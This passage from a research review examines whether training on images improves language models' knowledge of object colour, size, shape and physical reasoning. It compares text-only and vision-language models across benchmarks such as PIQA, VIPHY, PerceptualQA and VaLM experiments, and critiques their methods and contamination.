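With ordinary prompts, Oscar's biggest lead over BERT was on shape, at 46 points. After tuning, that lead fell to 5 points, so BERT's vectors already contained most of the information about shape, but the ordinary prompts failed to bring it out. Oscar kept a lead of about 20 points on colour and material, while the two were about equal on relative size from the start. With ordinary prompts, a larger BERT beat a larger Oscar on colour, 30.3% to 17.1%, so even the colour result depends on the model version and the method.

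Zhang and colleagues then trained CaptionBERT on Oscar's captions without the pictures. Its colour predictions matched people's judgements better than BERT's did, though not as well as Oscar's. They conclude that both the kind of text and the pictures made a difference.

Singh, Qasemi and Chen (2023), in *VIPHY*, found that training on captions alone could work better than training on captions with pictures. Their dataset covers the colours of about 14,000 objects, the relative sizes of pairs of objects, and which of two objects is usually higher up in a given kind of room. They trained their own BERT, CapBERT, on four million captions. To test each model, they froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict the answers from its output.

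| | Colour | Size | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 66.9% | 78.4% | 67.3% |
| CapBERT (captions, no pictures) | 70.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| FLAVA | 76.3% | 82.7% | 63.7% |
| CLIP | 80.0% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 90.1% | 88.2% |

Of the four vision-language models that Singh and colleagues tested, the two best lead on colour, but CapBERT beats all four on size and position, although it leads FLAVA on size by only a point. Models probably learn position well from captions because captions describe it. People write "a lamp on a table" under a photograph, and "on" in a caption nearly always refers to physical position, whereas other text also uses it in phrases like "on schedule". Captions are probably less useful for colour because people seldom write "a yellow lemon". CLIP can match the lamp's caption to the right photograph by detecting a lamp and a table, without learning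 which is on top.

The colour results also follow reporting bias. BERT did badly on food, whose colours people rarely mention, while CLIP did well on it. Text-only models did well on vehicles and electronics, where the colour is often worth mentioning. However, Singh and colleagues got their reference answers for colour by asking another vision-language model about cropped photographs, which may slightly favour models of that type.

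Yang and Silberer (2022), in *Are Visual-Linguistic Models Commonsense Knowledge Bases?*, had already compared models that started from BERT. UNITER and ViLBERT were trained further on captions with their pictures, and another BERT was trained further on the captions alone. The models were then tested without pictures on 13,259 three-option questions covering ten kinds of everyday knowledge.

| | BERT | BERT with captions | UNITER | ViLBERT |
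| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where things are found | 52.4% | 63.7% | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| Parts of things | 62.8% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 63.9% |
| Qualities ("a wet floor is slippery") | 68.1% | 66.0% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| All ten kinds | 65.0% | 61.9% | 64.0% | 60.7% |

In this table, UNITER scores nine points higher than BERT on where things are found, but this is not good evidence that vision helped, because the caption-only model gained even more. The pictures may have helped UNITER a little with parts and qualities, but ViLBERT, which trained on the same data and combines words and pictures differently, shows no such benefit. Overall, both vision-language models scored lower than plain BERT.

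### Matched pairs

Comparing CLIP with BERT can't isolate the effect of pictures, because the two models also differ in training text, size and training objective, and they need different test methods. Any of these differences could produce a gap between them. Even text-only models differed widely from one another in the VaLM experiments.

Comparing a matched pair of models removes most of these differences. Developers often build a vision-language model by training a finished text-only model further on images with text. If both versions are public, researchers can ask both the same text-only questions. Both share the same text pretraining, so any difference in their answers must come from the later training.

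Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested four such pairs on PerceptualQA, a set of 1,400 four-option questions about what people learn through their senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. They tried to write questions that people can answer by imagining the situation but whose answers are rarely stated outright in text.

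| Text-only model | Vision-language version | Text-only score | Vision-language score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | LLaVA-1.6 | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | LLaVA-1.6 | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | Qwen2-VL 72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

All four gained, by an average of 2.3 points. The best of the 24 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69.0%, and the graduate students who took a quarter of the questions got 86%.

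It is unclear whether the gains come from vision. On average the vision-language versions gained 2.7 points on the visual questions and 1.4 on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell. Vicuna gained the most on touch, 11 points, and more than five on taste. Pictures may give clues to how rough something feels, but they are unlikely to teach a model about taste. The extra training may simply have made Vicuna better at answering multiple-choice questions.

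The paired models are also less alike than they look. The researchers compared Qwen2-VL 7B, which had been through instruction tuning (training to follow requests), with a Qwen2 7B that hadn't. Comparing Qwen2-VL with an instruction-tuned Qwen2 7B, which scored 47.8%, would double the gain from 1.6 points to 3.2. On questions about colours in nature, though, the instruction-tuned Qwen2 scored 59.75%, exactly the same as Qwen2-VL, so there would be no gain.

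PerceptualQA's visual questions also don't mainly test knowledge of how things look. Of the 1,000 visual questions, 600 are about folding and rotating shapes, the outlines of letters and numbers, and the positions of body parts. One example is which way the opening of the digit 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 45% of the questions about symbols right, compared with 75% of those about colours in nature and 90% of those about touch. Much of the gap between models and people therefore comes from spatial reasoning, so a model could do badly even if it knew the colour of every fruit.

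Yang and colleagues also tested the models' vectors on 349 sets of three adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passes if its vector for "small" is closer to "little" than to "big". In the recent pairs, training on images changed the score by less than one point, except in one Qwen pair, where the vision-language version scored 2.6 points lower before it was tuned for chat. BERT did best overall, with 72%, and CLIP did best on the visual words alone, with 75%. Many failures came from spelling. For example, models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

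### Having knowledge and using it

A model may contain a fact and still not apply it when a question calls for it. Similarly, a person who knows that dogs are mammals may hesitate when told about a dog on a surfboard and asked whether the scene included any mammals. Training on images could give a model more facts or make it better at applying the ones it has.

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, tried to separate the two with seven matched pairs. For their main test, TaxonomiGQA, they turned the labels of photographs into written descriptions of scenes, then asked yes/no questions that replaced a specific word with a general one such as "canine" or "animal". A model got credit only if it also correctly answered four similar questions about wrong categories, so always answering "yes" would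 not earn a high score.

The vision-language version did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test contained no pictures. Some of these models may have been trained on the picture questions the test was built from. To check whether they had memorised the answers, Qin and colleagues asked the questions without the scene descriptions. Most of the models did little better than chance, so memorisation doesn't explain the gains.

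Next they asked about the categories directly, with questions like "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" In most pairs, both models now scored well and about the same. The vectors for category words were arranged in nearly the same way in both members of each pair, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Both versions also matched WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English nouns, about equally well. So training on images had hardly changed the models' knowledge of categories.

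The difference appeared when the words were part of a question. In the Qwen2.5 pair, which had the clearest gap on the main test, the researchers measured how much closer the vector for "dog" in the scene was to "mammal" in the question than to an unrelated word such as "fruit". This relative closeness predicted right answers better in the vision-language version than in the text-only one. The vision-language version's vectors for questions with a correct category were also easier to separate from its vectors for questions with a wrong category.

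The vision-language version did best on categories whose members look alike. This relation was weaker in the text-only version and could not be distinguished from zero. Horses and other equines look alike, for example, while fish and mammals share few visible features that mark them as vertebrates. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they connected a language model to an image encoder. Qin and colleagues note that their analyses are correlational and don't show that the images caused the better answers.

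Their conclusion may not extend to colour. Text teaches categories well, so the text-only models had little left to learn about cats and felines. Text states facts like a banana's colour less often, so the models could lack the knowledge itself.

### Gains on concrete questions

If pictures improve a model's knowledge of objects, the gain should be larger for questions about things people can see and touch than for questions about abstract things. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) tested this by comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them. They gave all four models seven sets of text-only questions and measured how concrete each question was by averaging the concreteness ratings of its words.

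The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of questions correctly, against 68.0% for its text-only counterpart, and the larger one 85.5%, against 78.8%. The gap grew as the questions became more concrete. These gains are several times as large as those on PerceptualQA and would be the best evidence so far that vision has to enter during training, but the scores on individual tests make them hard to trust.

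On PIQA, the smaller text-only Llama model got 35.3%. Each question has two options, so guessing would get about 50%, and on 1,000 questions it would practically never score as low as 35.3%. Mistral 7B, a text-only model of similar size, got 83% on PIQA in Park and colleagues' comparison. The Llama model was most likely failing to answer in the form that the scoring expected, since its prompt asked for an option letter "(A, B, C, D) or number". The vision model scored 71.9%, and much of that 36-point lead probably comes from answering in the expected form more often. Many PIQA questions involve household objects, so they probably make up a large share of the most concrete questions, where the gap was widest.

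The larger pair has the same problem to a lesser degree, scoring 54.0% and 74.5% on PIQA. Its next largest gain, nearly 14 points, was on Social IQA, which asks how people react to one another, so pictures of objects shouldn't help much there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of general everyday knowledge, the gain was one point.

Roy and colleagues also found that words of similar concreteness had more similar vectors in the vision models, which they attribute to visual grounding. If pictures were responsible, the concrete words should have changed more than the abstract ones. But the change was at least as large for the most abstract words as for the most concrete. In the smaller pair of models, the average distance between the most abstract words fell from 0.87 to 0.75, and between the most concrete ones from 0.76 to 0.66.

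The way Meta trained these models raises another doubt. Qin and colleagues cite the Llama 3 developers as arguing for leaving the language part unchanged during training on images. If Meta did this in Llama 3.2 Vision, the vision models should answer questions without images almost exactly as their text-only counterparts do, and something else would have to explain a gap of 36 points.

### What a matched pair doesn't control

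Training a model on images also adds text to its training data. The LLaVA and Qwen2-VL models were trained on captions, questions about pictures and written answers that were not used to train their text-only partners. In Yang and Silberer's results, captions alone produced all of the gain on where things are found. None of the studies of recent matched pairs includes a copy trained on the same captions and answers without the pictures, so even a reliable gain of two or three points could come from the extra text.

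These pairs also test only one way of learning from images, training on them after text pretraining is finished. By then the model already has a representation of bananas, and a comparatively short period of further training may change it little. A model that sees images from the start might learn more from them. Gemini was trained this way, but it has no public text-only counterpart for comparison.

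Comparing VaLM with its text-only counterpart comes closer to a good test, because VaLM had pictures from the start of training. But without retrieval, VaLM lost its lead on colour. This is evidence against the idea that the knowledge stays in the model, though a model always trained with pictures may also do badly without them because it was never trained that way. A better test would train three models from scratch on the same text, one with added captions and pictures, one with the captions alone and one with neither, and then test all three without pictures.

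## Do larger text-only models still lack the knowledge?

Paik and colleagues attributed their models' colour errors to a limit of text itself, and researchers have since tested that explanation on text-only models hundreds of times larger.

### T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters

In the undergraduate thesis *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World*, Shi (2021) tested T5, a family of models that Google trained on web text. The models range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

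Shi first took 15 animals, from the mosquito to the elephant, and had T5 fill the gap in sentences like "A cat is ___ than a bear". The model got a point if it gave "smaller" a higher probability in this sentence than in the same sentence with the animals swapped. Because the word is the same in both sentences, its frequency in the training text doesn't affect the score. The 60-million-parameter version was at chance, but the 770-million and 11-billion versions were far above it. On weight, the smallest version was again at chance and the two larger ones were above it, but the p-values imply that the 770-million version did better than the largest.

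Shi tested shape and colour only on the 11-billion-parameter version. The model scored 30 animals against a list of adjectives, and Shi used the scores to sort the animals into eight groups. These groups overlapped with the groups people made in Kim and colleagues' study by 70% for shape and 60% for colour, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

The published abstract of *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World* reports that the fit to human judgements improved dramatically with size, but that T5 doesn't know animals' colours as people do. The evidence about colour is thin. With 30 animals, the gap between 70% and 60% is three animals, and without scores for the smaller versions we can't tell whether accuracy on colour improves with size. T5 did improve with size when Liu and colleagues tested it on CoDa, the list of 521 objects with human colour ratings. Its zero-shot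 accuracy was 21% at 770 million parameters, 44% at 3 billion and 51% at 11 billion.

One of Shi's tests used 15 pairs in which the larger object is the lighter one, such as a beach ball and a bowling ball. T5 judged their weights well above chance but their sizes significantly below chance, so it tended to treat the heavier object as the larger one. Among animals, bigger nearly always means heavier, so a model can pass separate tests of size and weight without distinguishing the two. Fifteen pairs are too few to show how general this is, but they show why a good score on a test of a property may not mean that the model knows that property.

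### Typical colours in GPT-3 and PaLM

Liu and colleagues also ran CoDa on GPT-3 and on PaLM, a Google model from 2022, both trained on text. They gave each model a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and took the most probable of the eleven colours as its answer. In some runs the prompt also contained five worked examples. The table shows accuracy on the 198 objects with a single typical colour, which people have least reason to mention.

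| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

(OpenAI didn't publish the sizes of its GPT-3 versions, so those are outside estimates.)

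Choosing the most frequent colour word in Google Books scores 43.9%. None of Paik and colleagues' small models beat that score, but the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models nearly doubled it. The small models even had an advantage, because their scores are the best of several wordings, while Liu and colleagues used a single wording for the larger models. Liu and colleagues also examined ten of PaLM's errors and counted only one as a clear mistake, a picnic basket that PaLM classified as red. They attributed the rest to ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built.

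The five examples raise PaLM's score from 53% to 81%. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of 198 objects, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining. The examples may also show PaLM that the tester wants an object's usual colour, not the one that writers mention.

The full rankings of the eleven colours fit this reading. Without examples, the ranking from the largest PaLM had a correlation of 66 (out of 100) with the Google Books counts and 46 with people's judgements. With five examples, the correlations were 60 with the counts and 66 with people's judgements. So reporting bias still affects which word a large model ranks highest by default, even when the model has the correct information.

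Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the large models remember longer passages that state an object's colour. This would matter for whether the models generalise, but much less for whether text contains the information, because the models would still have learned the colour from text.

### PIQA since 2020

PIQA's history is harder to interpret, because the models differ in what they trained on and in whether they trained on the task. OpenAI's researchers reported a new record on it for GPT-3 in 2020, without tuning the model on any PIQA questions. These are some of the scores since the test appeared:

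| Model | Trained on text only? | Tuned on PIQA? | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, 355 million (2020) | Yes | Yes | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 124 million (2022 retraining) | Yes | No | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Yes | No | 83.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | No | No | 86.4% |
| People | | | 94.9% |

Text-only models have improved. Mistral 7B did better without any PIQA training than RoBERTa did after 16,000 examples, though it is still about 12 points behind the human panel. The best score in the table comes from Gemma 3, a Google model that also takes images, so its score can't show what text alone provides.

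### Test questions in the training text

PIQA's writers worked from pages on instructables.com, so some of their wording was on the web before the test existed. Developers check for such overlap by searching the training text for word sequences that also appear in the test questions.

The share of PIQA questions flagged as overlapping with training data has risen as training collections have grown. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored about three points lower on the rest. *GLaM* (Google, 2021), which trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens, flagged 902 of the 1,838 validation questions, or 49%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reported 55% and estimated that the overlap had raised scores by about eight points, which is more than the gap between RoBERTa and Gemma 3.

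These figures probably overstate the problem, because a flagged question shares some run of words with the training text, but that text needn't contain the answer. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), by another group at Google, reports that both the goal and the solution overlapped in 93 questions, or 5%. If a model would have got 80% of those right anyway, seeing the answers to all 93 would raise its total score by only one point. Questions that resemble web pages may also be easier because they describe common tasks, in which case a lower score on the others isn't a sign of memorisation.

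*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) measured the longest run of text that each PIQA question shared with a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and found little overlap. However, this method requires long matches, and educational pages may contain fewer craft instructions than the web as a whole. The effect of leakage on PIQA scores is therefore uncertain, and anywhere from about one to eight points seems possible.

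### Right answers without the question

Models can also score well without either memorising the questions or reasoning about objects. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the goal from each PIQA question and asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between the two solutions. It got 77.1% right, compared with 86.4% when it had the goal. When they replaced the goal with meaningless Latin filler, it got 71.4%. On Winogrande, another test with two options, deleting the question brought accuracy down to 49.8%, about chance, so this check can show when a model has to guess.

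Part of the explanation is sloppy writing. Chizhov and colleagues used another model to look for errors in PIQA and detected grammar mistakes or typos in 34% of the wrong solutions but only 13% of the right ones. Likelihood scoring favors fluent text, so a model gets some questions right just by assigning higher probability to clean English.

But a model can also reject a wrong solution because it is physically odd. Blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band makes little sense whatever the goal is, and a model needs some knowledge of tin cans to find it improbable. So Gemma's 77% without the goal may partly reflect knowledge of objects. Correct answers on PIQA can draw on fluency and plausibility as well as physical knowledge, and the total score doesn't separate them.

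### More than 100 languages

*Global PIQA* (2025) addresses some of these problems with new questions in 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers contributed to writing or checking them. Most of the questions were written by hand, and native speakers checked all of them. One part has 100 two-option questions per variety, mostly written directly in that language, and about 60% of these refer to things like local dishes or customs. The other part has 103 four-option questions translated from English into 131 varieties, so that scores can be compared between languages.

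In the newest scores, from a 2026 revision, some commercial models averaged over 90% on both parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every English question in the translated part right, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached 99% in their best language. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, averaged 82.4% on the translated part and 84.9% on the other. No full human study exists, but fifteen people who answered questions in their own languages averaged about 95%.

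The translated questions were meant to be hard for models. Their writers excluded very easy items and borrowed ideas from older tests of physical reasoning, and some questions come from items that at least one leading model of 2025 got wrong. About two thirds of the questions first drafted were about the properties of objects and how they interact. Gemini's perfect English score is therefore much better evidence of physical knowledge than a high score on the old PIQA.

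*Global PIQA* isn't evidence about text-only models, because Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude all take images. It also isn't limited to physical properties. Many contributors sent in questions that weren't strictly about them, and the organisers widened the test to everyday knowledge in general, including social customs and the locations of monuments.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% in English but 32% on the same questions in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, where guessing would get 25%. Gemini obviously still has its knowledge of physical objects when the language changes, but it can't read Ekpeye well enough to use it. A low score may therefore reflect how a question is presented rather than a lack of knowledge, and this could be true whenever a small model fails an English test.

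The English questions in the two-option part still have PIQA's weakness. Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% when the question was shown and 79.7% when it was hidden, though with only 100 questions, that five-point gap could easily be chance.

### Stories that reverse the usual facts

A model that only repeats familiar associations should fail when a story contradicts them. *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) tests this with 139 sentence templates that imply which of two objects is larger, filled in with nouns. "A key box contains a key" fits the usual sizes, but "A key box contains a monitor" reverses them, so the right answer in that context is that the key box is bigger.

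| | Story fits usual sizes | Story reverses them | No story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa (large) | 69.2% | 41.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-3 | 85.6% | 41.5% | 76.4% |
| People | 81.4% | 79.8% | 79.1% |

GPT-3 scored below chance on the reversed stories, so it often gave the usual answer despite the story. It scored 57% on these stories when the sentence contained "in" or "into", but 30% when only other words, such as the verb, implied the sizes.

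Such failures are evidence that text teaches typical sizes, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that language models don't understand the physical world. With no story, GPT-3 scored within three points of people, and it went wrong on the reversed stories because it relied too heavily on typical sizes. BERT scored about 50% in every condition, and the reversed stories didn't lower its score, presumably because it had little knowledge of sizes for them to conflict with.

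*POSQA* (Shu, Han et al., 2023) varied the phrasing instead. It has 12,000 questions about the relative sizes of 92 things, from a proton to the universe. Half take the form "Is A bigger than B?" and half "Which one is bigger between A and B?" GPT-3 got 52% of the yes/no questions and 69% of the "which" questions right. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got 69% and 73%.

GPT-3's 52% is a poor measure of what it knows about sizes. Shu and colleagues also report a score that averages how well a model handles the "yes" and "no" cases. GPT-3 got 0.38, and a model that always gives the same answer would get 0.33, so GPT-3 must have given the same answer to nearly every yes/no question. Shu and colleagues noticed that it often started with the wrong answer and then explained the matter correctly.

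They also put the objects' sizes in the prompt. GPT-3.5's score rose to 90% on both kinds of question with the true sizes, and fell to 38% and 29% with the two sizes swapped. So GPT-3.5 mostly followed a false size that the prompt stated outright, whereas GPT-3 mostly ignored a size that it had to infer from a verb. The way a prompt presents a conflicting fact can therefore make a model look too attached to what it learned in training or too ready to abandon it.

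POSQA is also an odd test of perceptual knowledge. People learn the size of a proton or a galaxy largely from text, as the models do, and never by looking at it.

### Properties that change with the object's state

A banana is yellow when ripe and brown when rotten, so a model that has memorised "bananas are yellow" knows the colour of only some bananas. *WINOVIZ* (Jin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,380 questions about properties that change in this way. Each gives a sentence about an object, for example that the last banana in the house was rotten, and asks which of two descriptions fits, "The banana is yellow" or "The banana is brown". A harder set of 200 questions replaces the colour, shape or material with another object that shares it, such as "the color of an egg yolk" for yellow and "the color of a tree log" for brown.

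The questions come in pairs with the same two options but different states of the object. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

| | One step | One step, pairs | Several steps | Several steps, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 86.2% | 72.7% | 68.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-3 | 84.2% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 81.2% | 72.0% | 45.0% |

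GPT-4 may have trained on images, but GPT-3 and FLAN-T5 (a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions) did not. Text-only models can therefore answer most one-step questions about how an object's appearance changes.

On the harder set, GPT-3 answered 58.5% of the questions correctly but got both questions right in only 22% of the pairs, so it got exactly one right in 73%. Since the two questions in a pair have opposite answers, it must have chosen the same option both times in those pairs. GPT-4 did this in 54% of the pairs. In most pairs, then, the state of the object made no difference to either model's answer, as one would expect if the models simply preferred one of the two phrases.

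To find out which step goes wrong, Jin and colleagues separated working out what state an object is in from knowing how an object in that state looks. On 160 one-step questions, GPT-4 got 96% right on the first and 89% on the second, and FLAN-T5 got 93% and 83%. Both models did worse on appearance, and some of the gap may reflect facts they hadn't learned from text.

The larger fall on the harder set more likely comes from difficulty combining facts. A model may know the colours of a ripe banana and an egg yolk but still fail to connect them when it has to answer immediately. With worked examples in the prompt, having GPT-3.5 write out its reasoning raised its score on pairs in the harder set from 28% to 34% but lowered its score on the one-step questions.

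Kondo, Shu, Jin and their colleagues all used models from 2023 or earlier, so those models' failures are a poor guide to current ones. The commercial models tested in *Global PIQA* reason at some length before answering, which is the kind of help needed for the multi-step questions.

### The same text, a larger model

Developers usually train all the sizes of a model family on the same text. Liu and colleagues note that this makes comparisons within a family the safest, although OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-3 than Google did about PaLM. PaLM with 8 billion parameters named the typical colour of 53% of single-colour objects, and PaLM with 540 billion named 81%. If both were trained on the same text, that text contained enough information to get at least 81% right, and the smaller model made more errors because it was less able to use it. Paik and colleagues observed a real bias in the models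 of 2021, but they were wrong to treat it as a limit on what models can learn from text.

When a text-only model answers new questions correctly, the information must have been in its training text in some form. A wrong answer may mean that the text lacked the information, but it may also result from the model's size or the wording of the question. Low scores for early models were therefore never strong evidence that text leaves out the physical properties of objects.

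Larger models' success with colour doesn't carry over to every other property, however, because a model can't learn from text what nobody wrote or implied. PIQA can't show which properties text fails to convey, because it combines flexibility, shape, tool use and the order of steps in one score. Shi's pairs of light and heavy objects come closer, because a model has to tell two related properties apart. A convincing test of whether large text-only models still lack physical knowledge would do the same for flexibility, texture and hardness, using newly written questions and a large model never trained on images.

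## Is it the retrieved picture that helps?

Large text-only models already know that bananas are yellow, so a system that looks up pictures can give the right answer without using them. Its score can also rise because it predicts text better, or because the image encoder learned about bananas in its own training. To test whether the pictures are responsible, researchers remove them, replace them with random ones, or swap in ones that show something false, while keeping everything else the same.

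### VaLM without its pictures

Wang and colleagues trained VaLM, a model that retrieves images for every word, and then removed or randomised the images. The table also includes their matched text-only model. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| | MemoryColor | ColorTerms | RelativeSize | Perplexity (Wikitext-103) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
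| Text-only GPT-2 | 44.1% | 39.1% | 47.2% | 36.4 |
| VaLM, no pictures | 43.1% | 40.5% | 59.4% | 39.2 |
| VaLM, random pictures | 41.5% | 38.5% | 49.6% | 37.9 |
| VaLM, retrieved pictures | 54.0% | 52.7% | 85.0% | 35.8 |

VaLM lost its lead on both colour lists when it was given random pictures instead of retrieved ones, so the pictures have to match the words. On MemoryColor, it got about 14 more of the 109 objects right with retrieved pictures than with random ones.

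Without pictures, VaLM also predicts ordinary text worse than the text-only model, so some of its drop on the colour tests may come from this general disruption. The text-only model is therefore the fairer comparison, and VaLM with pictures scores about ten points higher than it on MemoryColor.

But that lead depends on a small design choice. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of VaLM that retrieve pictures in the same way and differ only in how they convert the pictures' vectors for the attention step. The versions scored 47.9%, 48.6% and 54.0% on MemoryColor, so two of the three beat the text-only model by only about four points, or four to five objects. The researchers chose the best version using these same test scores, so its gain would probably be smaller on new objects.

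With 1 million pictures to retrieve from instead of 200 million, VaLM lost only two points on MemoryColor and three on RelativeSize. This makes sense for colour, since nearly any photograph of an object shows its typical colour. The shape score held up with 10 million pictures but fell from 62.8% to 48.5% with 1 million, below the text-only score.

The most direct evidence that VaLM uses what the pictures show comes from a test with apples. When asked for the colour of an apple, VaLM gave red the highest probability. When Wang and colleagues replaced the retrieved pictures with pictures of green apples, the probability of "green" rose and that of "red" fell. Better word prediction can't explain this, because the words were the same both times. Wang and colleagues report the test for only one kind of object, so it shows that VaLM can read a colour from a picture but not how often it does.

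### The two points on PIQA

Wang and colleagues report none of these controls for PIQA, where VaLM with eight pictures beat the text-only model by 2.1 points. That gain is small enough that it could be partly chance. The public validation set has 1,838 questions. If they used it, the standard error of a score near 64% is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,838) = 0.011, or about 1.1 points.

Both models answered the same 1,838 questions, so the standard error of the difference between their scores depends on d, the share of questions that only one of them got right. It is roughly √(d / 1,838). If d is 15%, the standard error is 0.9 points and the gain is 2.3 standard errors. If d is 30%, the standard error is 1.3 points and the gain is 1.6 standard errors. Wang and colleagues don't report d, so the evidence for a gain could be anything from fairly convincing to weak. The calculation also ignores how much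 the results would vary if both models were retrained from new random starting points.

Even a real gain could come from better word prediction. Wang and colleagues themselves say that VaLM did almost equally well on PIQA with four pictures and with eight because the two versions predict text about equally well. In the control that Park and colleagues ran on PIQA, only about 0.2 points of the gain could be attributed to the picture.

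### CLIP's vector for the words alone

Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2024) removed VaLM's picture search in *Improving the Efficiency of Visually Augmented Language Models*. VaLM uses CLIP's vector for the text only to search for pictures. Their model, BLIND-VaLM, passes that vector directly to the layer where VaLM combines words with pictures. They trained BLIND-VaLM and a new copy of VaLM on the same 10.5 billion tokens.

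| Test | Options | VaLM, retrained | BLIND-VaLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemoryColor | 11 | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| ColorTerms | 11 | 41.9% | 46.4% |
| ViComTe colours | 12 | 20.5% | 22.6% |
| ShapeITC | 3 | 40.5% | 40.1% |
| RelativeSize | 2 | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| Things Not Written in Text (sizes) | 2 | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| Average | | 33.3% | 34.5% |

BLIND-VaLM and VaLM perform about equally well. Most of BLIND-VaLM's lead comes from ColorTerms, which has only 52 objects, so the 4.5-point difference there amounts to about two objects. BLIND-VaLM took 530 hours of processor time to train, compared with 1,200 for VaLM. Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that retrieving images isn't essential for adding visual knowledge to a language model.

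This is good evidence against the need for a search, but it doesn't show that images are unnecessary. CLIP's text encoder learned from captioned images, and in Alper and colleagues' tests it could name the typical colours of most objects without a picture. BLIND-VaLM may therefore get its visual knowledge from images too, through CLIP's training instead of a search.

The tables also lack a plain GPT-2 trained on the same text for the same time, so it is unclear whether either model gained any visual knowledge. The retrained VaLM beat the original study's text-only GPT-2 by only about three points on each colour list, whereas the original VaLM beat it by 10 and 14 points. This comparison is loose, because the retrained VaLM had 40,600 training steps instead of 500,000 and predicted text noticeably worse. Still, BLIND-VaLM could match VaLM because neither has much more visual knowledge than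 a text-only model would.

BLIND-VaLM's results on other tasks also suggest that CLIP's vector adds more than visual knowledge. BLIND-VaLM beat the retrained VaLM by seven points at sorting encyclopedia entries by topic and by more than three at predicting the last word of a passage, and knowing the colours of objects would hardly help with either task. A better control would replace CLIP's text encoder with one of the same size trained only on text. If that model did as well on colour, the gain would come from having a second text encoder, not from the images CLIP was trained on.

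Some of the knowledge that a retrieved picture supplies was already in the image encoder. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected pictures of 708 kinds of object that each have one usual colour, turned the pictures grey and evened out their brightness. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the usual colour from an encoder's vectors, and tested it on kinds of object that it hadn't trained on. Always guessing the most common colour would score 14%. With vectors from different sizes of DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures, the classifier scored 42% to 48%. CLIP's vectors also did better than guessing, but not clearly better than those of encoders trained without text.

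To test whether the classifier was using traces of the original colour left in the grey images, Chen and colleagues used pictures of objects repainted in the wrong colour. In grey versions of these pictures, the classifier could still find the object's usual colour but not the painted one. So when VaLM retrieves a photograph of a banana, the vector may carry "yellow" both from the photograph and from what CLIP had already learned about bananas.

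A model needs some training to extract the colour from such a vector. Wang and colleagues also tested CLIP by itself, having it find a picture and choose the colour word that fitted it best. It scored 26% on MemoryColor, while VaLM scored 52% with one picture per word.

### How one size test gave 85% and 26%

The original VaLM scored 85.0% on RelativeSize, and the retrained one scored 26.0%. The test has two options, so guessing gets about 50%, and on 486 pairs 26% is about ten standard errors below that. Shorter training might bring a model down to chance, but it can't explain a score so far below it.

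The two studies worded the question differently. Wang and colleagues used six yes/no prompts that all asked whether the first object was bigger, such as "Is a sofa larger than a cat?" Ontalvilla and colleagues asked "Which is bigger?" and "Which is smaller?", with the two objects' names as the answers, or asked whether one object was "larger or smaller" than the other.

A model that knows nothing about sizes should score close to 50% on the new prompts. If it always names the first object, for example, it is right about "bigger" exactly when it is wrong about "smaller". A model forced to choose between the two options would score 26% only if it knew many of the sizes and usually gave the opposite answer. More likely, the model could answer with any word, and the scoring counted everything except the right one as an error. If so, the 26% and the 85% measure different things.

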